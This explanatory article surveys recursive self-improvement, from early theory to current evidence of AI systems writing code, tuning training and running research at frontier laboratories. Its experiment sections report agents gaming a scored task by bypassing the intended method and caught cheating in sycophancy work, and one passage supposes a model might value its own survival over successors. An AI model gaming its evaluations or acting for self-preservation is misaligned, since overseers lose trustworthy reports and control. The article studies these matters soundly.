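# Recursive self-improvement in AI development: how models help build their successors, and what distillation adds

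## What is recursive self-improvement, and how is an AI model built?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce still better ones. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of building AI systems. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now give a growing share of that work to their existing systems. Some publications, including Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, use the term only for a later stage that no company has reached, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor entirely on its own.

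In one example from July 2026, OpenAI was preparing two new language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. They were its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a smaller, cheaper model named Luna. Luna had finished the first and longest stage of its training but still needed the second, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher typed a loosely worded instruction into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Sol then found suitable training settings, picked the chips, launched the run and checked that it was working.

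An OpenAI researcher compared this to a job for a team of senior colleagues. Another employee, Jason Liu, later gave a more modest and probably more reliable account. He said most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training, and Sol's task was to adapt them to a smaller model. He estimated that this saved two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks of work. Luna is Sol's smaller sibling, not its successor, so the episode shows a model doing part of the work of training another model, but does not yet show a model producing something better than itself.

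### The idea before language models

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how one machine could build another as complex as itself. He supposed that machines below a critical size can only build simpler machines, while machines above it can build more complex ones, and that the process can then become "explosive" (quoted from his manuscript in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*).

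In 1965, Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

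The last step is the doubtful one. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better designers do not guarantee an explosion. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, or the designers may run short of something they need, such as computing power.

In 2001, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took up Good's argument with the idea of a "seed AI", a program that starts with modest abilities and improves its own design. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, Yudkowsky thought it important that the program get better at improving itself, not only at its tasks. A chess program would qualify if it found a better way of learning chess and used that to find an even better one, but not if it only learned to play stronger chess. Nobody seems to know for certain who first used the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but Cunningham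 and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with popularizing it and think it plausible that he coined it.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, gave the idea its strictest form in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites. It searches for proofs from axioms that describe its hardware, its surroundings and the goal it should maximise. It adopts a new version of itself only after proving that switching now will serve the goal better than continuing to search. The proof must therefore account for any better rewrites the machine might still find.

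The drawback is that the machine must reject any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, even if the benefit is real. Schmidhuber named the machine after Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. In their review of the field, Zhang and colleagues found that the self-modifying programs researchers do build no longer require proof. These programs try a change, measure the result on a test that people wrote, and keep the change if the score goes up.

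### A loop that runs through a laboratory

Seed AI and the Gödel machine are both single programs that edit themselves. In today's loop, models help build their successors, and Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" now refers to.

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, has an enormous number of them. Neither people nor models can yet read through the weights and fix a weakness the way a programmer fixes a line of code. To get a better model, a laboratory normally changes its methods or its data and trains again. An existing model can help with that work by writing the training code, running the tests or suggesting what to try.

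Models sometimes help build their successors indirectly, by helping to design the chips used for training. In Google's AlphaEvolve system, Gemini models propose changes to code, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. According to Google DeepMind (2026), AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design that Google then built into its next generation of TPUs, the chips on which it trains and runs its models. The design can lead to a better model only after people have manufactured the chip, installed it and trained a model on it.

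People also remain involved in this process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much of AI research as a long effort to get one new improvement into a core model. Researchers design the improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful idea into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest. OpenAI's staff still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

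The tools used to build models have changed faster than the process outlined here. At Anthropic, staff wrote their own code in 2021 and were copying short snippets from chatbots by 2023. Since 2025 they have had agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. These agents can now work for hours and delegate to other agents.

### How a laboratory builds a frontier model

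Researchers begin with small experiments because a full training run is too expensive to test an untried idea. They train many small models, compare them, and repeat the promising tests at larger sizes to see whether the gain holds. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of models, and the other 90% to experiments. Experiments are counted broadly here as training that did not directly shape the weights of a public product.

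Meanwhile, other staff prepare the data. They gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to include. They also split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Better filtering can improve a model without changing its design.

Pretraining comes next, and it is usually the longest single run. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares this guess with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly, so that the right token would have had a higher probability. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The usual measure of success is the loss, which for a text of N tokens is

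loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(each token, given the tokens before it).

A token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. A lower loss therefore means better prediction, and a model has to learn a good deal about the subject matter to predict text well across science, code and argument.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, the stage that Sol ran for Luna, addresses this. Developers first show the model examples of good answers, sometimes taken from a stronger model (a form of distillation). They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can run the code to score a programming task, but a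 reliable grader for essays is much harder to build. The balance between the stages differs from one model to the next, but *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, still lists the ingredients as pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which means making a model do what people intend.

Developers measure a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix a real reported bug in a real software project, and the project's own tests are run on the result. A benchmark is saturated when models score close to 100%, because it can then no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a better one. Anthropic notes that scores on SWE-bench went from the low single digits to saturation in two years. Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. OpenAI's July launch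 announcement, *GPT-5.6* (2026), gave Sol's score as 7.8%, and two months later OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra. Because individual benchmarks become saturated, researchers who follow progress over years often rely on scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score.

Before release, the developer also tests the model for dangerous abilities and looks for ways around its safeguards. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used about 700,000 chip-hours on automated attacks against its own models, equivalent to running a single chip for about 80 years. It published the findings in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places all three models in the family, including the one that had just post-trained Luna, below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

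After release, the finished model is put to use, which is called inference. Its weights stay fixed, and it answers each request token by token. Both customers and the laboratory's own researchers use it. At OpenAI, researchers used GPT-5.6 to diagnose failures, tune training systems, run experiments and interpret results. This makes the process recursive, because the finished model becomes one of the tools for building the next.

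### The inputs, and how to measure better methods

Cunningham and colleagues group the inputs to this process into a few categories and collect the public estimates for each. The estimates are patchy, especially for the years since 2024.

| Input | What it does | Public estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Research labour | People choose, design and judge the work | Staff at frontier laboratories grew about 2–3 times a year, 2023–2025 |
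| Experiment compute | Tests research ideas | About 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 |
| Training compute | Produces the weights of the final model | Grew 4–5 times a year since 2010 |
| Inference compute for research | Runs existing models as research assistants | No figures for spending |
| Data | Supplies what the model learns from | Very few figures for spending |

Methods are the remaining ingredient. A laboratory can use a good training method in every later run at no extra cost, whereas a chip can do only one job at a time. The standard measure of methods is algorithmic efficiency, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Halving the compute needed therefore doubles the efficiency. In the simplest version of their model, capability depends on efficiency multiplied by training compute,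 so doubling either one has the same effect.

People in the industry call a single gain of this kind a compute multiplier. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the term in a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed. Suppose a model of a certain quality takes 100 units of computation to train. With a 4x multiplier, a laboratory can train the same model with 25 units, or spend the full 100 on a model that would previously have taken 400. Brown added that multipliers stack, which would mean that a 4x method and a 1.5x method together give 6x.

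That is true of some methods and not of others. When a method needs two processes and the total computation is their sum, improving only one of them soon has little further effect on the total. If each process takes half of the computation, eliminating the first one's share only halves the total. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel in Gemini by 23%. A kernel is a small program that performs one of the model's core calculations on the chip. Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%.

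Over the years, the gains have nonetheless been very large. GPT-2 was OpenAI's leading language model in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues write that by 2026, better methods had cut the training needed to match its pretraining loss by a factor of 700. Spread evenly over seven years, that is about a 2.5-fold improvement each year.

The factor of 700 has limited scope because it tracks one fairly small model and one measure, the loss. Estimates of the general rate vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of threefold a year for pretraining alone, and estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year for the whole process, including post-training. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work they also discuss, found that the rate depends on model size, at about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Seven years at the slower rate would give a factor of only 17. Gundlach's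 result also suggests that better methods may not be enough by themselves. If many of them give their full benefit only in very large training runs, a laboratory that found them faster would still need the chips to use them.

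## What separates the weak form from the strong form?

People who write about recursive self-improvement agree that it involves feedback, in which the abilities of today's models affect how good the next ones are. They disagree about how much feedback the term requires. Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe three uses of the term in a note for METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems.

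The broadest use of "recursive self-improvement" covers any feedback. Cunningham and Whitfill attribute this use to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Elon Musk and the online forum LessWrong. Willison also uses the term this way, defining it as "when AI systems help train their successors". In this sense, recursive self-improvement is already under way. The attribution to LessWrong is only roughly right, because the definition on the forum's reference page, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, also requires a system to get better at making improvements to itself.

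Others reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the growth rate keeps rising. Cunningham and Whitfill cite as an example the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but will not lead to a fast takeoff, a sudden leap in capability.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the term in the third sense, which requires full autonomy. Patel and Clark could therefore agree on everything that happens in a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there.

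Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up the term in their technical work. They define four narrower ones.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | A system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technical improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI, with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs |
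| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |

Most technologies have feedback loops, and AI has long had them. Automatability is about who could do the work, and the last two terms are about pace.

### Where to draw the line

Writers have not agreed on what "weak" and "strong" mean. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), a Chinese article on how to regulate the technology, sets a full standard that requires a system to find its own shortcomings, propose a change, make it, submit to independent evaluation, and need fewer people each round. Every public case so far falls short of that standard and counts as "weak".

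The LessWrong post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* divides self-improvement differently, into "easy" and "hard" forms. In the easy form, AIs replace human researchers and build a separate, better AI. In the hard form, a system changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be easy, even with no people involved, though most other writers would call it strong.

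Here, the weak form means that models do a large or growing share of the work of building their successors, while people set the aims and judge the results. The strong form means that an AI system can design, train and check its successor without needing people for any step. A laboratory with such a system could still employ researchers, because the law requires it or because the laboratory has been slow to reorganise. Cunningham and colleagues make the same allowance when they distinguish automatability from automation. Unlike automatability, the strong form sets no limit on cost, so a system that could do everything at ten times the price of a human team would still qualify.

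A researcher named Yang told the German magazine Der Spiegel (2026) that today's practice is not genuine recursive self-improvement, for two reasons that match the two jobs the weak form leaves to people. First, people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, whereas a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. Second, models are not good enough at evaluating their own results, so developers have to check those results.

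### How much the AI does, and whether the gains compound

How much of the work AI does is a separate question from whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A single scale that runs from a little help, through full automation, to an intelligence explosion combines the two.

Suppose an AI system does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and its first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, because the easiest ideas are used up first. If each doubling also makes the system work 1.5 times as fast, the second takes eight months, the third nearly eleven and the fourth more than fourteen, so progress slows even though no people are involved.

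Now suppose that each doubling makes the system three times as fast, while the next doubling takes twice as much work. The doublings take six months, then four, then 2.7, then 1.8, and infinitely many would fit into 18 months. That is an intelligence explosion by the table's strict definition. A real system could follow this pattern for a while, but not to the end. The outcome depends on whether research speeds up by more than ideas get harder to find. The arithmetic is the same if people direct the work.

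The two questions give four combinations. In the mildest, AI does little and the gain does not compound. One example is automatic search for hyperparameters, the settings that a laboratory chooses before training, such as how far each step may move the weights. The engineer Eric Drexler notes in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that modern search methods often need a tenth of the resources that trying every combination would take. The search program does not get better at searching as a result.

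AI could also do all the work and still run out of gains. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel already runs at half of the chip's maximum speed, no AI system can do more than double its speed. STOP, a research program from 2023, shows something similar on a small scale. It uses a language model to improve other programs and then to improve its own code. According to the summary in *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with a weaker model, although the loop was equally automatic in both cases.

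The reverse combination is strong acceleration with people still in charge. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading toward this scenario, in which people choose the research directions and judge the results while AI does most of the rest. A company of 100 people could eventually do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the whole research system mathematically, supports this possibility. The feedback depends on how much of a model's potential help remains after testing, training and deployment. That share can be high even with many people involved, provided they evaluate and merge the AI's contributions efficiently.

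This speedup has a limit, though. If choosing directions and checking results made up 5% of the original work, and people could never do that part any faster, the whole process could never go more than 20 times as fast. It could pass that limit only if people made fewer decisions or each decision covered more work. Anthropic reports that the second change is happening to some extent, but also finds that human review of code has become a bottleneck. So the weak form could produce a very large acceleration, but it is harder to see how it could keep accelerating indefinitely.

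In the last combination, AI does everything and the gains compound. No example of this exists, but Good had it in mind in 1965, and it is close to Anthropic's most extreme scenario, in which people move into oversight and the pace of progress depends on computing power and how fast AI finds more efficient methods.

### Grids, ladders and routes

Several groups have tried to replace the loose vocabulary with a classification. In the largest attempt, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers by what the system improves and who checks the improvement.

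Most of the papers concern one of four things a system can improve. The largest group, 393 papers, covers the system's behaviour in use, including its answers, its memory and its harness (the prompts and tools that turn a model into an agent). Another 340 cover training on data or rewards that the system produces itself. In 318, the system improves the evaluator, which is whatever decides which version is better, and in 139 it improves AI research as a whole. The remaining 60 deal with theory, limits and safety.

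The other axis is the amount of human review, which has three degrees. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, changes are evaluated by an automatic signal and people audit the outcomes. In the third, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. Nearly everything in the survey is in the middle degree. Chen and colleagues reserve "open-ended" recursive self-improvement for closed loops that also modify their own evaluators, and they found very few. Only one person classified the work. Laboratories also publish only part of what they do, so the survey may be missing the most advanced work.

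The grid also takes the goal as given. It records who checks a change against the current criterion, but not who asks whether that criterion is still the right one. In the weak form, people also question the criterion, so a loop could count as closed on this grid and still fall short of the strong form.

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers proposed a scale instead, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Their paper, *The Last AI Built by Humans*, defines five levels. People lead most of the development at the lower levels, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. A Chinese explainer, 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* (2026), says systems at levels 2 and 3 look for their own ways to improve and decide what experience to gather, and it places most current systems there. At level 5, the improvement mechanism itself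 can change.

The same level number can mean different things on different ladders. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) has levels 0 to 3, and level 3 is already full recursive self-improvement. An agent at level 0 follows a fixed plan, and at level 1 it adapts the plan during a task. At level 2 it keeps what it has learned for later tasks, but a fixed procedure, the updater, determines how it changes. At level 3 the updater changes too. Several methods that their inventors present as recursive self-improvement reach only level 2 on this ladder.

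*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats recursive improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it defines as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The other routes are greater scale, a new kind of AI, and large collectives of agents. Better research lets a laboratory run faster models, more capable models and more copies of them, and each of these can speed up research again. Genewein and colleagues expect the effect to be largest if AI research is fully automated, but they also count partial forms as recursive improvement, such as a model that selects or writes training data for the next one.

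Three examples show how differently these schemes classify the same system. In the first, a model reads its own failures and rewrites the standing instructions in its prompt. In the second, an agent rewrites its own tools. In the third, an older model trains a new one. The placements below follow from the schemes' definitions, but another reader might move some of them by a level.

| | Self-revising prompt | Agent that rewrites its tools | Model trained by its predecessor |
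|---|---|---|---|
| What improves, in Chen and colleagues' grid | Behaviour in use | Behaviour in use | Training, or research as a whole |
| Level 0–3, *Vision in the Era of Agents* | 1 for a single task, 2 if the change lasts | 2, or 3 if it also rewrites the updater | 2 with a fixed training recipe, 3 if the models revise how they improve the recipe |
| Level 1–5, Chinese ladder | 2–3 | 2–3, or 5 if it can change how it improves | From 1 for following a recipe to 5 for changing how it improves |
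| Route, in Genewein and colleagues | More capable system | More capable or faster system | More capable, faster or more numerous systems |
| Weak or strong form | Neither by itself | Weak if the tools help build models | Weak if people set aims and check, strong if it needs nobody |

The agent that rewrites its tools is the hardest to classify. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, released in 2025, a coding agent edits its own program to produce descendants. Each descendant takes coding tests, and an archive of earlier versions supplies the parents for the next round. The rules for choosing parents stay fixed, which suggests level 2. But *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses a different criterion, which is whether a change that the system keeps affects how it produces the next improvement. The agent meets this criterion because it edits itself with the same coding skills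 that the tests measure.

A later system, Hyperagents, goes further by combining the agent and the program that modifies it in a single editable program. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that even such a system may be unable to change the rules for testing and accepting changes.

In an experiment in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a coding agent improved its programs while the agent itself stayed the same. It wrote control programs for a simulated robot and repaired them over several rounds, using its notes and test scores. In a comparison group, it wrote a new program from scratch each time. The repaired version did better in 26 of 34 rounds, by 15 percentage points on average. Repair made the results more dependable, but the best program from each approach was about equally good, with repair ahead in five of the eight trials and rewriting in three. The agent was no better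 at repairing programs by the end.

These ladders measure how far a system can alter its own method of improvement, not how much it speeds up AI development. A small program that edits its own editing rules may reach the top and have no effect on the next frontier model. A model that trains its successor by a fixed recipe could rank lower even if it saves a laboratory months of work.

### Is there a "self" in the loop?

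Salvaggio's question about what the "self" refers to suggests an objection. When an old model helps train a new one, the old model's weights do not change. The new model is a different set of numbers, and both belong to a company that also supplies the staff, chips and money. On this view, the company is using its earlier products to get better at making new ones, and no self improves. Even *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) defines the idea as an AI system creating "another, better AI system", which sounds more like a successor than a self.

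The usual reply is that "self" describes a structure in which the output of a process goes back into it. Programmers call a compiler self-hosting when it translates the source code of its own next version, and nobody takes this to mean that the compiler has an identity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* takes this structural view when it treats the models and the process of testing, training and deploying them as one system.

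Drexler accepts much of the objection and drops the word "self". In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, he describes improvement spread over thousands of specialised tools and the people who combine them, and rejects the idea of a single entity that rewrites itself into superintelligence. One of his examples is automatic differentiation, software that works out how a change in each weight would affect a model's error. Researchers once derived this by hand for every new type of model, and automating it let many more people experiment with neural networks. Better coding tools, data preparation and experiment tracking each remove another obstacle. He thinks removing all of these obstacles would amount to a revolution, even though removing any one of them brings only a modest gain.

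Drexler's account fits the weak form well. It also leaves the strong form possible, since a collection of tools could in principle come to do every step without people, and Drexler expects comprehensive automation of research tasks. But if he is right, the change is less likely to happen at the moment one program decides to rewrite itself.

Almost any technology can qualify under the structural reply. People use computers to design better computers, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that a definition this loose could apply to technology since the dawn of humanity. The loop therefore needs a stated boundary, and the choice of boundary can change whether a system qualifies. Suppose a better model earns more money, which its developer spends on chips for training the next one. The chips are an outside input if the system is the model and its research tools, but they are part of the loop if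 the system is the whole company, in which case the same growth could count as self-sustaining.

Whether a system changes itself or trains a separate successor may matter more for safety than for speed. The LessWrong post argues that a system which changes its own design while keeping its goals runs no risk of creating a successor with different goals. That is true only because the definition assumes that the goals survive, and the post offers no way to ensure that they do. When one model trains another from scratch, nobody can assume that the new model will share the old one's goals. The post suggests that the older model might then have a reason to help people slow down, if it values its own survival and cannot be sure of the successor's goals.

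## Which parts of building the next model do AI systems do now?

How close a laboratory is to the strong form depends on which jobs still need a person. The research group Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI used this list to sort the tokens that its researchers' coding agents produced in 2026. In January the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were producing more tokens in every category, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the total.

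Token counts are a rough guide, because a decision about what to study next may take a paragraph while the code to test it takes thousands of lines. But Anthropic's evidence also indicates that AI writes most of the code and does much of the work of running experiments, while people make most of the decisions about what to study. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. Outsiders got a closer look for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

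### Writing code

In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code, while the 80% figure covers only code that went into production. That figure may be slightly too low, because the tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because automatic generators, not people, produced some of the rest.

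The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after little change from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, which its research staff put at about fourfold in March (the median estimate). METR (2026) roughly estimates that eight times the code means about 2.8 times the work (the square root of eight) if a researcher used to spend half of the working day on code and AI helps with nothing else. The result falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code.

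AI systems write some code that people probably would not have written. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

People still set the goal, but they less often have to tell AI systems how to reach it. Anthropic tracks how often Claude clearly finishes a coding task without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same job would take a person two to three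 days. The success rate calls for some caution because another copy of Claude decides which sessions count as successes, and users don't correct mistakes they don't notice.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. This figure measures how long the agents ran, and an agent may achieve much more or much less in eight hours than a person would. The data therefore don't support the description in Kahn (2026), *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, of three days of research output per human day. Use is also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of model time a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

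OpenAI's agents also need more supervision than the length of the tasks they complete suggests. Someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Making training code faster

Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases. It asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

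Anthropic warns against treating the 52x figure as a speed-up of real training, because the multiple depends on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement. Comparing models on identical code is more informative, and so is comparing them with a person, although the 4x figure for a person reflects only about a working day of effort.

Code that experts have already tuned leaves much less room for improvement. AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of a Gemini kernel is one example, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports others. The system sped up FlashAttention, a routine that helps a model relate the tokens in a text to one another, by up to 32.5%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. The rule had been in use for over a year, and Google gained this capacity without buying more chips. With AlphaEvolve,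 tuning a kernel takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

AlphaEvolve's first contribution to chip design was a small edit that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. The new circuit then had to pass checks that it still gave correct answers. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. In two days, the system also found better rules for deciding which data to keep in a computer's fast memory; a similar effort by people had previously taken months. In July 2026, Google made the system available to all of its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

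All of this work depends on a verifier, which is anything that checks a model's output independently of the model, such as a test suite or a timer. AlphaEvolve can try thousands of bad ideas because a program rejects them using little compute. People still choose what to optimise and what the verifier should measure.

### Running experiments

OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown too. Researchers ask one another for less help with broken experiments. One of the main support channels gets fewer posts, and one team has stopped holding office hours.

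Anthropic has published a fuller test of what agents can do with an entire project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety, which is how a weak model can train a stronger one well. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

In the main version, the models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. A weak teacher with half a billion weights labelled the examples, often wrongly, and a student with four billion weights learned from those labels. The score was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

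gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the student gets when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000 of computing and model time, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent had its own workspace and access to a server that scored its attempts, and the agents shared a forum and a code store. They proposed the ideas, ran the experiments and decided what to try next. One of their simpler methods recovered 75% of the gap by keeping only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the strong model already grouped them.

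The comparison favours the agents because they had several times as many working hours and could invent methods, while the researchers were tuning existing ones. But 800 hours of research for $18,000 is cheap, and an organisation can add agents far more easily than it can hire researchers.

Besides the problem and the score, the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these directions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had. However, giving the agents a detailed workflow made their results worse.

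The agents' best method also worked on new kinds of data, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The next best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's normal training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the original gap, so the method that reached 97% may never have been tested on a production model. The agents tended to come up with ideas that relied on features of the particular data and models they had worked with.

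The agents also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On a coding task, an agent ran the programs to see which worked instead of training the student to judge them. The researchers caught these attempts and disqualified them. People therefore had to check the agents' methods as well as their scores, even though they had chosen the problem because it was easy to score.

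In a follow-up, Anthropic had agents train models to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In one part of the study, which comes close to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. This version had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

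A weaker model quickly and cheaply did a part of post-training that a laboratory's own staff would normally do. It refined known methods more than it found new ones. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of the agents' proposals across the project used one published technique. People chose the benchmarks and did not check whether the better behaviour would survive further reinforcement learning. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

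### Reviewing the work

At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to the codebase for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. The company tested the reviewer on old changes and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Some very good engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful.

Another weakness of the test, which matters more over time, is that engineers wrote the faulty code in it, whereas Claude now writes most of the code. A model reviewing code may well share the blind spots of the model that wrote it if both are from the same family, and testing the reviewer on old bugs made by people cannot show whether it does. This is one reason to keep people in the review, even though they have become the bottleneck.

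### Choosing the next step

An investigation consists largely of small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these decisions, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

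Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the figures do not show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision fell into one of these two groups, with win rates of 64% and 20%, researchers would have to go wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions for the model to do better overall. The rise from 51% to 64% is still progress on hard cases, and a model that is good at spotting wrong turns could help a researcher even if it would be a poor replacement.

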